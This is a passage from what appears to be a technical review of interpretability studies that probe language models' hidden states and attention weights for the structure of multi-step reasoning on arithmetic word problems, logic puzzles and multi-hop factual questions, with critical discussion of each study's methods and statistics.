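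The necessity probe's results suggest that the network may find the quantities it needs by working backwards from the question over several layers. In a 20-layer model, the probe could identify needed quantities close to the one in the question from the early layers, but more distant ones only from later layers. Depth also affected how many problems the models solved. On problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, a 20-layer model with 576 numbers per hidden state solved 87.4%, while a 4-layer model with 1,920 solved 27.3%, despite having about twice as many parameters.

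### Mistakes present before the first step

The models almost never computed unneeded quantities on ordinary problems, so Ye and colleagues kept the problem text but asked for a different quantity. Some correct solutions then included unneeded quantities, and the researchers checked how the necessity probe had classified those quantities before the model wrote anything. The table gives results for problems with the question at the end.

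| Operations in the original problem | Longest training problems | Accuracy on all quantities | Accuracy on quantities the model computed needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 93.4% | 31.6% (105 of 332) |
| 21 | 15 | 95.7% | 49.2% (224 of 455) |
| 28 | 21 | 89.9% | 17.1% (225 of 1,314) |
| 32 | 21 | 92.0% | 23.6% (370 of 1,566) |

Across both question positions, the probe correctly labelled only 17% to 49% of the needlessly computed quantities as "unnecessary". It labelled the rest as necessary, so in most cases the error was already readable from the hidden states before the solution began. Puduppully and colleagues later found that such quantities mostly lead to the original question's answer, which suggests that the error may come from the model picking up hints in the problem text about the likely question.

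The match between the probe's labels and the model's output doesn't prove that one caused the other, because some quantities may be hard for both the probe and the model to classify. To test for a cause, researchers could change the hidden states until the probe labels E unnecessary and see whether the model then leaves it out. The probe's correct labels also need an explanation, since at the upper end of the range it labelled almost half of the needless quantities correctly and the model still computed them.

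The evidence is weaker for incorrect solutions. Ye and colleagues looked at the first incorrect step, where the model often tried to compute a quantity before its inputs were available. They attribute these errors mainly to hidden states that wrongly represent the quantity as ready. But when the model wrote its most likely solution, the readiness probe correctly labelled such quantities "not ready" in 57% to 76% of cases, and the probe for "ready and necessary" was correct in 41% to 59%. Both ranges are far below the probes' usual accuracy of 98% or 99%, so misrepresented readiness is connected to these mistakes, but many of them must have another source.

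### Why general-purpose models may differ

An iGSM model trains on only one task, with a constant supply of new problems from the same templates and solutions that contain exactly the necessary steps. This creates strong pressure to separate necessary quantities from unnecessary ones. Ordinary text contains relatively few worked solutions, and these often include unnecessary remarks or calculations. A general-purpose model can also write a plan before it calculates anything, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan would reduce the need for a hidden one.

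Ye and colleagues see a connection between their findings and models such as GPT-4, but don't claim that the findings apply directly. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o a simplified version of iGSM with arithmetic modulo 5 and five worked examples. GPT-4o scored close to chance on problems with 11 or more operations, and GPT-4 Turbo on problems with 9 or more. Both made the same kinds of mistake as the small models, computing quantities that were unnecessary or not yet ready to be computed. These are 2024 models, so the scores are out of date. The comparison covers only what the models wrote, and two models can make the same written mistake for different internal reasons.

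### Depth and distance on GSM8K

On GSM8K, Zhong and colleagues found the same overall pattern as in rule-based deduction. In Qwen3-14B, the scores for depth, distance and adjacency rise through the early layers, peak across a broad band of middle layers and then decline. The other models they tested, from Qwen3 and other families, generally show this pattern too.

The GSM8K scores are mostly higher than those on ProofWriter. Zhong and colleagues think this may be because GSM8K's statements are more realistic and easier to tell apart than ProofWriter's short sentences about a single character. But the same differences helped the text baselines, so the margin over those baselines matters more than the score. Zhong and colleagues show the GSM8K results only in charts, so the exact margin is hard to determine. The results also cover only the longer problems that passed their filter.

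They also tracked 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 as the models wrote their solutions. Graph F1 generally rose before accuracy did, and the versions finished in the same order on both measures. But the curves were noisier than on ProofWriter, and repetition may again account for part of any rise.

Dawes and colleagues found a weaker signal in the model's own solutions. On problems the models solved correctly, the correlation with the gold labels at the best layer was 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the chat model, it was 0.52 for depth and 0.26 for distance. These correlations exceed the shuffled-label baseline, and probes trained on five separate parts of the data found broadly similar directions in the hidden states.

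A correlation of 0.29 is still of little use for rebuilding a graph. Suppose the gold distances have a standard deviation of 2 arrows. Always guessing the average gives a typical error of 2 arrows, and the best linear prediction from the probe's output reduces it to

2 × √(1 − 0.29²) = 1.91

With a correlation of 0.49, the typical error would be 1.74 arrows. The published probes could not determine where individual arrows go, though hidden states might contain much more than the probes recover.

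Dawes and colleagues describe the GSM8K signal as weaker than the one in their artificial tree task. For depth, however, the correlation is higher on GSM8K. It was 0.49 on GSM8K and 0.37 on the trees for the same reasoning model, and 0.52 on GSM8K and 0.34 on the trees for the chat model. The comparison isn't exact, because the tree figures appear to include problems that the models got wrong, and small trees have only two or three levels. But one would also expect a difference in this direction if the probe relied on position, because position is a poorer guide to depth on a route that goes up a tree and then down again.

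### Possible reasons for the gap

The two groups changed almost everything at once, so no single difference can explain their results.

| | Zhong and colleagues | Dawes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold graph | from the benchmark's worked answer | from the model's own solution |
| Text under the probe | a statement placed after the problem | a step the model wrote |
| Input to the probe | the full averaged hidden state | its top 10 principal components |
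| Score for depth and distance | Spearman correlation within each graph | Pearson correlation |
| Models | mainly Qwen3-14B | two older 14B models |

Errors in the gold graphs probably explain only part of the gap. If the errors are random, they lower a correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the labels that reflects the correct graph. With a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.54. It would appear as 0.29 only if reliability fell to 0.23, meaning more than three-quarters of the variation in the labels was noise. The language model that judged the steps may have been unreliable, but probably not that unreliable.

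Compression to 10 numbers may matter more. Keeping more components helped in the tree task, and GSM8K solutions vary in many more ways than lists of node labels. The main components may encode a problem's topic, with the dependencies between its steps spread over the smaller ones.

The text could also make a difference, because an appended statement is a single sentence, while a step in a model's own solution might contain an equation, a comment and a restatement of the question, whose hidden states are averaged together. The depth score for appended statements could also be higher because some of them are given facts that repeat the problem.

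The effect of the metric is harder to predict. Spearman correlation depends only on order, which is easier to get right than spacing. Dawes and colleagues appear to pool steps from all solutions, which can inflate the score, or lower it if the probe misjudges a solution's length.

Researchers could separate most of these explanations without generating new solutions. Using the solutions and graphs from Dawes and colleagues, they could first fit the probes to the full hidden states, then calculate Spearman correlations within each graph. Finally, they could place each solution step directly after the problem and rerun the model. A large change at any point would identify one cause of the gap.

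### When sub-answers become readable

Researchers can test when a model's hidden states contain each intermediate result, instead of looking for links. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine general-purpose models this way on short symbolic problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" The prompt includes three solved examples, and the model writes its solution in the same format: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. The models solved almost all the problems.

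Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. Every value is a single digit, so each probe chooses among ten classes. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no calculation, such as 2 + 3, appeared in both sets. They counted a value as readable once a probe reached 90% accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer and position for Qwen2.5-7B. All three problems ask for A.

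| Problem | Variable | Calculations it takes | Before the written solution | During the written solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
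| | C | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Before the models began writing a solution, the probes recovered one-step results about half the time and did little better than guessing on longer calculations. On the two-equation problem, five of the nine models had the same score for A, 17.8%. This is probably the share of the most common digit, because answers restricted to single digits aren't evenly spread. The figures are the highest from many probes, so they are more likely to overstate than understate what a linear probe can read. While a model was writing its solution, the probes could read each result the answer needed a few tokens before the model wrote it.

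Changing the order of the equations made little difference. When A = 2 + 3 came before B = 1 + A, a model could in principle have calculated both values while reading, but the best probe accuracy for B before the written solution was only 21.6%. The timing also stayed the same when Kudo and colleagues replaced the three matching examples with 50 examples of mixed types.

In the last problem in the table, C is a distractor that the answer doesn't need, and no probe predicted its value with more than 44% accuracy. But before the written solution, accuracy was almost as high for C (43.7%) as for B (47.7%), which the answer does need. The large difference appears only during the solution, where the model writes out B and leaves out C. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid computing unnecessary values, but the low accuracy for C is weak evidence that the model had identified C as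 unnecessary while reading the problem.

These findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, because a model can represent that Y depends on X without having calculated either value. Before the first step, probes could read the plan in iGSM but could not read most of the values in the symbolic problems. No one has yet shown both results in the same model. The iGSM models were trained on a single task, and Kudo and colleagues didn't probe for dependencies.

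Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching to test which hidden states affect the output. They copied hidden states from the model's run on one problem into its run on another, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed to match the first problem. Copying from the written solution often changed the final answer in this way, while copying from the problem statement had little effect. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the equation B = 2 + 3 in the written solution, but hardly at all on the same equation in the problem statement. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" in turn depended on "B = 5".

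In these problems, each result therefore depended on the step just before it that contained the necessary information. This goes further than the probes because it shows a link in the computation. However, the researchers kept the rest of the text fixed and let the model generate only the token under test, so the experiment doesn't show how a model chooses its steps. Hidden states also mix different information, so copying them can change more than the intended value. The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and in models outside the Qwen family the problem statement had a weak effect on "B = 5". Kudo and colleagues limit their claim of faithfulness to controlled settings like this one.

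### Reasoning without written steps

Some models replace the written solution with a series of vectors that they never turn into words. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a method for training such models. A single network learns to write out the steps in one mode and to produce a fixed number of "thought" vectors in the other. Training makes the hidden state just before the answer similar in both modes.

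The model in the main experiments has only three layers and produces six thought vectors. It starts with the first input, then repeatedly multiplies by the next one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 4, 7 and 3, the intermediate result is 4 × 7 + 1 = 29. The next step gives 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, so the answer is the remainder, 38.

On problems of this length, probes could read the intermediate result at all six thought vectors. They couldn't read the last input there, because attention carried it directly to the position where the model gives its answer. On problems with one more step, probes could read both intermediate results. With four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results, even when the problem had 31 steps.

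Liang and Pan attribute part of this change to the arithmetic. When the modulus is 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the earlier number can't be recovered from the result. Multiplying by any of 30 of the 50 possible inputs loses information in this way, and the answer to a long problem may depend very little on its early steps. With a prime modulus, only multiplication by 0 loses information, so the model had to keep track of more of the history. Its accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read. Liang and Pan found a similar transition in a second artificial task, where they could control how much information each step lost.

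A correct gold graph may therefore contain steps the model can skip. The graph of a long problem is a chain through every intermediate result, but its early steps may not affect the answer. GSM8K has no remainders, so this shortcut doesn't arise there, although word problems may allow others.

In the short problems, some readable information also appears to go unused. Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored the original hidden states at one position at a time. Restoring the first thought vector corrected about 80% of the answers, while restoring a late one corrected none. When they limited the answer position to information from one thought vector, any of the first four recovered most of the accuracy, but the fifth and sixth did not. The intermediate result was still readable at those last two vectors, but neither test showed that the answer relied on it there.

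### From values to dependencies

Suppose a probe reads 14, Ernesto's future age, from the hidden states before a model has written anything about the Jayden problem. This doesn't show that the model will use the 14 to calculate Jayden's future age. The model could also get 7 by adding half of 11 to half of 3, in which case the 14 would be a correct intermediate result that the 7 doesn't depend on.

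The order in which values become readable is weak evidence about whether the model calculated one from another. If 14 becomes readable before 7, the model may have used 14 to calculate 7, but two separate calculations could also finish at different times. The opposite order would be more informative, because if 7 consistently became readable first, the model probably didn't calculate it from 14, unless 14 was already present in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

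A probe can also find the right number for the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, two different quantities are both 21, so finding 21 with a probe doesn't show which one the model has represented. Kudo and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the numbers across thousands of problems, which makes it unlikely that two variables always match. On GSM8K, researchers would need to test several versions of each problem with different numbers.

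A probe's failure to find a value doesn't rule out a dependency either. At the start of an iGSM solution, the model hasn't written any values, but the probe can already determine which quantities depend on which. The GSM8K probes may also succeed even if the model hasn't solved the problem, since the appended statement about Jayden's future age already supplies the 7.

Researchers could test this directly by appending the false statement "In 3 years, Jayden will be 9 years old" and comparing its depth score with that of the correct statement. If the scores were the same, the probe would be detecting the quantity's place in the solution, regardless of its value. If the scores differed, the hidden states would also reflect whether the number fits the problem, which would suggest that the model had done at least some of the arithmetic.

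## What probes find in rule-based deduction

Unlike word problems, deduction puzzles involve no arithmetic, and each comes with a proof, so researchers don't need a language model to draw the gold graph. Zhong et al. and Hou et al. both used ProofWriter for this reason.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, used templates to turn small logic programs into English puzzles. Each puzzle has a theory and a statement to judge, such as "Charlie is quiet". The theory consists of facts such as "Charlie is blue" and rules such as "If someone is blue then they are kind". In one version, anything the theory can't prove counts as false. Another version also allows the answer "unknown". A model can't answer from memory, because its training text contains nothing about this Charlie.

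Probing results on ProofWriter cover only short deductions, because the proofs have at most five steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) calls such depths shallow and reports that models fail on simple linear proofs of more than ten steps.

In the original proofs, facts and rules alternate as nodes. For example, "Charlie is blue" leads to the rule about blue people, which leads to "Charlie is kind". Zhong and colleagues leave out the rules and draw an arrow from each fact a rule uses to the conclusion it produces. This makes every node a short sentence about a character, but it also means the probes don't test whether the hidden states identify the rule behind an arrow.

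A generated puzzle can still have more than one correct graph. Tafjord and colleagues list every proof of each statement, and some of the deepest questions have over 3,000 proofs. When they trained a model to write proofs, they picked one of the shortest at random. Hou and colleagues removed puzzles with several annotated proofs, which is safer for probing because two proofs of one statement can place the same intermediate conclusion at different depths.

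### The proof that Fiona is nice

The theory in the Fiona example describes four people and has nine rules. It gives two facts about Fiona, that she is cold and that she is kind. The proof uses only the first and goes from "cold" to "green", "young", "smart", "red" and finally "nice".

The graph has six statements and seven arrows. Five arrows form this chain, and the other two skip steps, from "green" to "smart" and from "green" to "nice". So "Fiona is green" supports the answer both directly and through the chain. Joining every pair of statements one level apart would miss only the two arrows that skip steps and give a graph F1 of 0.83.

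The adjective in a statement is a poor guide to proof depth. With the same rules, it takes one step to prove that Erin is nice, two for Dave, three for Gary and five for Fiona, because the theory gives different facts about each person. Proving that Fiona is smart takes three steps, while the theory directly states that the other three are smart. This helps explain why the step text without the theory was a weak baseline on ProofWriter.

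The rules also connect "green" and "nice" in both directions. Under one rule, people who are green and red are nice, and under another, all nice people are green. If the theory had stated that Fiona was nice and left out that she was cold, the arrow would run from "nice" to "green". A model has to combine the rules with the facts about a particular person to get the direction right.

### Which layers contain the structure

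Before Qwen3-14B generates any text, probe scores for depth, distance and adjacency rise quickly through the early layers, reach a broad peak around layer 25 of 40, and decline mildly towards the end. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the last layers may shift to information less closely related to the overall reasoning structure, but they call this speculative.

As with GSM8K, these curves and the comparisons with baselines and between models appear only as charts, so readers have to estimate the correlations by eye.

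Zhong and colleagues also measured the depth probe's error separately for statements at each depth from 0 to 5. Averaged over layers, the error was similar at all depths, but the layer with the lowest error came later for deeper statements. We would expect this pattern if the model worked through the proof as the layers progressed, establishing "Fiona is green" before "Fiona is smart".

At least two other explanations are possible. Statements at depth 0 are usually given facts, and the model may recognise a repeated sentence in an early layer without any deduction. That can't explain a shift among the conclusions, but a change in the overall level of the probe's scores could. Suppose a probe predicts 1 for a statement at depth 0 and 4 for one at depth 5, so both errors are 1. If all its predictions are half a point higher at the next layer, the error falls to 0.5 for the deep statement and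 rises to 1.5 for the shallow one, although the probe separates them no better than before. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues report that shallow statements became slightly harder to place in the layers where deep ones became easier.

Comparing the order of the scores would avoid this problem, because adding a constant to all the scores wouldn't change their order. At each layer, researchers could check how often the probe ranks depth 1 above depth 0, depth 2 above depth 1, and so on.

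Arrows that span larger differences in depth became readable in even later layers. The chart for this result rescales each group separately, so it shows at which layers arrows become readable but not how readable they are. The layer is also uncertain for the longest arrows, because the test set has only 88 adjacent pairs with a depth difference of five. If this group's unscaled scores barely change between layers, chance could determine which layer scores highest.

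*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) provides some independent support for a layer-by-layer process. The researchers looked for traces of forward chaining, a procedure that applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the known facts and repeats. They aligned intermediate hidden states with the model's output space and read off which facts the model represented as provable, without training a probe on labels. A logic solver supplied the correct answers. On problems no deeper than those used in training, models with more layers represented the provability of intermediate steps more clearly throughout the problem statement.

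### Rebuilding one proof

Zhong and colleagues show how the reconstructed graph changes across layers for a test problem with six gold arrows. At layer 0, before attention has moved any information between tokens, the order of the statements is unstable. At layer 7, the depth scores are still close together, and the procedure draws many arrows, including several correct ones. At layer 15, three intermediate conclusions are in the right relative order, but the graph still has many extra arrows.

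The reconstruction is best at layer 22, where it recovers five of the six arrows, with few wrong ones and a nearly perfect order. At layer 28, the order is the same, but the longest correct arrow is missing and several wrong ones have returned. More wrong arrows appear at layers 34 and 40. The January version had no adjacency probe, and its best reconstruction in the corresponding example recovered four of six arrows. Predicting direct links separately may have helped, although one example isn't enough to establish this.

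On the test set, recall is higher than precision at every layer, so the graphs contain most of the correct arrows but also many wrong ones. This is probably partly because the researchers choose the thresholds that give the highest F1. Adding an arrow raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1, so at an F1 of 0.70, any chance above 35% is enough. Thresholds chosen for precision would be better for studies that require reliable individual arrows.

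The January version also reports that F1 stayed near its maximum over a wide range of distance thresholds, provided they weren't too strict. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on careful tuning. But a loose threshold admits most pairs, and joining every pair at different depths in the right direction would already give an F1 of about 0.54 on the current test set. How far F1 stays above 0.54 therefore matters more than how wide the range of thresholds is.

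### Model size and family

The January version compares six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Peak scores rise with size, most clearly for distance. Post-training has a smaller effect. Among three 4-billion-parameter versions, the instruction-tuned and reasoning models scored slightly higher than the base model or gave more stable results. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the readable structure comes from pretraining.

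Part of the size effect could come from the probes. Larger models generally have longer hidden states, which give a linear probe more weights, and they often have more layers from which to pick the highest score. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers per hidden state, while the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models both have 5,120. Comparing those two larger models avoids the difference in width. For the others, researchers could project every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions and use development problems to choose one layer per model.

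Probe scores also rise through the early layers and peak in the middle in models from other families, including the 32-billion-parameter K2-Think, although the scores vary with size and training. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to Qwen3, but all the models received the same templated puzzles, so any cue in the templates would be available to all of them.

### MechanisticProbe

Three years earlier, Hou and colleagues had used a method called MechanisticProbe to look for reasoning trees in attention weights. They applied it to GPT-2 on an artificial task and to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ProofWriter and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions.

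For ProofWriter, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the theory and the statement to judge, and collect the attention weights.
2. Average the weights over all attention heads. (Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights.)
3. Combine the weights for each statement's tokens, so that the statement has one number per layer, and leave out layers whose attention the model can do without.
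4. Compare these numbers with those of labelled statements to decide whether the statement is useful. The classifier, k-nearest neighbours, takes the most common label among the most similar examples.
5. Use the same kind of classifier to predict the height of each useful statement in the tree.

With four solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA did not need attention in 13 of its 32 layers on ProofWriter, which left 19 numbers per statement. The classifiers have no weights to train, which limits what they can learn about the task.

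Hou and colleagues also ran the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. Their final score is the share of the possible improvement over that baseline:

score = (F1 − F1 of untrained model) / (1 − F1 of untrained model)

For example, with 24 statements in the theory, the F1 for finding useful statements was 0.533 with LLaMA and 0.484 with the untrained model. The score is 0.049/0.516, or about 9%.

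In the artificial task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, with k from 1 to 8. The tree has the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as its root. After GPT-2 was trained on the task, probes scored 77% to 94% at finding the k smallest numbers and 88% to 98% at identifying the answer among them. Before training, they scored at most 26% and 21%. The probes could read the k smallest numbers from the early layers, but the answer only from around layer 10 of 12.

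The two stages could also fail separately. When the researchers used lists of 64 numbers and increased k to 32, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. The score for finding the k smallest numbers stayed above 30%, while the score for picking out the answer dropped to zero at around k = 20. The high scores on the easier task should be read with some caution, because the model probably attends to a number in the list in order to copy it, however it found the answer.

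Hou and colleagues kept only ProofWriter trees of depth 0 or 1. The table gives their scores for depth 1, both with four examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning.

| Statements in the theory | Accuracy, four examples | Useful, four examples | Useful, fine-tuned | Height, four examples | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 45% | 48% | 93% | 96% |
| 8 | 92% | 27% | 40% | 84% | 96% |
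| 16 | 90% | 17% | 21% | 78% | 89% |
| 24 | 86% | 9% | 17% | 80% | 94% |

The strong scores for height may show very little about reasoning. In a ProofWriter tree of depth 1, the leaves are facts and the statement above them is a rule, so a probe can predict height by telling a fact like "Erin is cold" from a rule like "If someone is cold then they are rough". A trained model could easily attend differently to these two kinds of sentence even if it never combined them. The same difference could explain why statements at height 0 became readable in layer 2 and those at height 1 only in the middle layers.

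ARC's science statements don't divide this simply into facts and rules, and the height scores were lower, at 62% for trees of depth 1 and 53% for depth 2. The scores for finding useful statements were about 97%, yet LLaMA answered only 56% and 55% of these questions correctly. It often attended to the relevant statements and still chose the wrong answer.

Hou and colleagues excluded deeper ProofWriter trees because a model can combine the statements in more than one order. Suppose Erin is cold, cold people are rough and rough people are white. A model could first conclude that Erin is rough. It could also merge the two rules into "cold people are white" and apply that to Erin, without representing her as rough. The Fiona graph has the same ambiguity, because all its intermediate conclusions are ones a model would reach by starting with facts about Fiona and working forward.

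### Tests of the attention probe

Hou and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2 to test whether it used the attention patterns. Some heads focused on numbers of a particular rank and others on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% most sensitive to position had little effect, so GPT-2 needs the heads that respond to rank. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-2 follows the proposed tree, because almost any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to distinguish numbers by size.

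For LLaMA on ProofWriter, the researchers drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems and compared the average scores with accuracy. The correlation was 0.71 for height and 0.27 for finding useful statements. These figures describe groups of problems, so they can't show how well the probe predicts a single answer. Zhong and colleagues compared individual problems in their January version. Correct answers tended to have better depth scores, but the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially.

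Hou and colleagues also negated one irrelevant statement in each theory by adding "is false". Accuracy fell by around 10 percentage points on problems with height scores below 0.7, and rose by around 4 points on those with high scores. The difference suggests LLaMA was less easily distracted when its attention matched the tree. But negating an irrelevant statement shouldn't improve accuracy, so the 4-point rise gives an idea of how noisy the measurement is.

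### What attention adds

An attention weight has a source and a destination, so it can show which statement the information at a token came from at a particular layer, but an averaged hidden state doesn't record this. If the hidden states for "Fiona is smart" contain its place in the proof, a probe can't show whether the model worked this out from "Fiona is cold" or in some other way. Zhong and colleagues also run each appended statement separately, so no attention weight connects "Fiona is young" with "Fiona is smart".

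Attention weights can also fail to show which statements the model used. The fine-tuned LLaMA answered 100% of the depth-1 problems correctly, but with 24 statements the score for finding the useful ones was only 17%. The model may have combined the relevant fact and rule at an earlier token, so that the last token could use the result without attending to the original statements. Averaging over heads hides information too. If one of LLaMA's 32 heads puts all its attention on the right rule and the others put none there, the average is only 0.03.

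Later studies therefore examine individual heads. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) traces links between two layers of a small model. Some links copy a symbol one or two positions forward. Others complete a rule. From a position that holds A, the model finds a rule of the form A > X and retrieves X. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows several kinds of head in Qwen3-8B on a ProofWriter example, including heads in which each token attends almost entirely to itself.

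Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, went further by testing what the heads do. They had four models solve puzzles whose facts were single letters and write the deductions in a fixed notation. The models were mostly confident about the notation but less so about three decisions: which fact to use next, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. For each decision, the researchers changed a relevant fact or rule in the prompt, then restored one head's original output to see how far the original choice recovered.

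The heads that processed facts and rules were concentrated in earlier layers than the heads used for decisions. Of the decision heads, those for matching facts to a rule's conditions came first, followed by those for choosing a fact and a rule, and then those for determining whether to stop adding facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

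When Nguyen and colleagues switched off about 3% of heads, chosen for their effect on these decisions, the share of correct steps on their own puzzles fell almost to zero. Switching off the same number at random did much less damage. On ProofWriter, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell to 29.2%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give. The models also lost more general knowledge than when random heads were switched off, so the chosen heads aren't used only for deduction.

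These experiments identify parts of the model that affect each written step, which neither averaged attention nor averaged hidden states can do. But the models' earlier conclusions were in the context when they wrote each later step, so the experiments don't show whether a model has already worked out the later steps when it writes the first one.

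## What probes find in multi-hop factual and commonsense questions

In a multi-hop factual question, the model has to supply the facts from what it learned in training, whereas a ProofWriter puzzle states every fact and rule its proof needs and a GSM8K problem gives nearly all of its numbers. An example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother's name is Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two facts.

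In a multi-hop question, recalling one fact depends on recalling another. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model would first recall the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, and then use his name to recall his mother. The name isn't in the prompt, so attention can't retrieve it from an earlier sentence, and the model has to pass it from the first hop to the second in its hidden states. Researchers usually examine these states at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity (here the word "Superstition") and at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They also make the model answer immediately, because writing "Stevie Wonder" first would turn the second hop into an ordinary question about a named person.

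The reasoning graph is a simple chain of two facts, so depth and distance are of little interest. It is unclear whether the model's computation of the second fact depends on the first.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested each hop separately. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them through three sizes of LLaMA-2, a 2023 Meta model.

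For the first hop, they applied the model's own output layer to the hidden state at the end of the description (the logit lens), which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. They then changed the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") and checked whether the original prompt scored higher. It would do so in 50% of cases by chance.

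For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increased the recall score, then checked whether this made the two sets of predictions more alike. The chance level is again 50%, which they confirmed with an untrained model. The table gives the results at the best layer.

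| LLaMA-2 model | Recall higher than with another song or other subject | Recall higher than with another relation | Nudge makes predictions more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity, but not at using it. The evidence that models use the entity is also weaker than the percentages suggest, because the test records only the direction of the effect, so an intervention that barely changes the predictions counts as much as one that changes the answer.

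When the researchers varied the subject, both tests succeeded in 46% of prompts for the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. However, the tests individually succeeded in 71% and 64% of prompts, so both would succeed in about 45% even if the results were unrelated. The joint result is therefore little evidence that the model is more likely to use what it recalls when its recall is good.

These averages combine question types with very different results. In 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts. All three models exceeded that rate on questions that identify a country by its leader and ask for its national anthem, whichever part of the description the researchers changed.

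### A second hop that may start too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied which layers the two hops happen in, and why a model that knows both facts can still fail to combine them. Their examples include "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly by itself.

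The researchers read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to put its hidden states into words. They write a second prompt containing short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ending in a placeholder, x. They replace the hidden state of x with the one under study and have the model continue the text. If the continuation describes John Lennon, they count him as readable at the layer the hidden state came from. The table gives the average first layer at which the bridge entity was readable at the end of "Imagine", and the average first layer at which the answer was readable at the end of the prompt.

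| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Correct answer, right answers | Correct answer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
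| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge entity became readable before the answer in every model. Biran and colleagues infer that early layers resolve the first hop and later layers the second. If the first hop finishes late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact needed for the second.

The table only partly supports this explanation of the failures. In four models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3.0 layers later when the answer was wrong, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. The correct answer was also readable at the end of the prompt in 33% to 65% of the failed cases. In those cases, the model may have completed the second hop and then predicted something else.

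Patchscopes may also place the first hop at too early a layer, because the transferred hidden state passes through more layers of the model before it is read out. If the hidden state contained only "the performer of Imagine", those layers might resolve the phrase to "John Lennon". A linear probe can't add a recalled fact in this way.

To test the explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer of the same run, giving the model extra layers to finish. This back-patching produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position. A case counted as a success if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Making the same number of attempts with unrelated hidden states would show how many successes are due to the number of attempts.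 The researchers describe back-patching as an analysis tool, not yet a practical way to answer questions.

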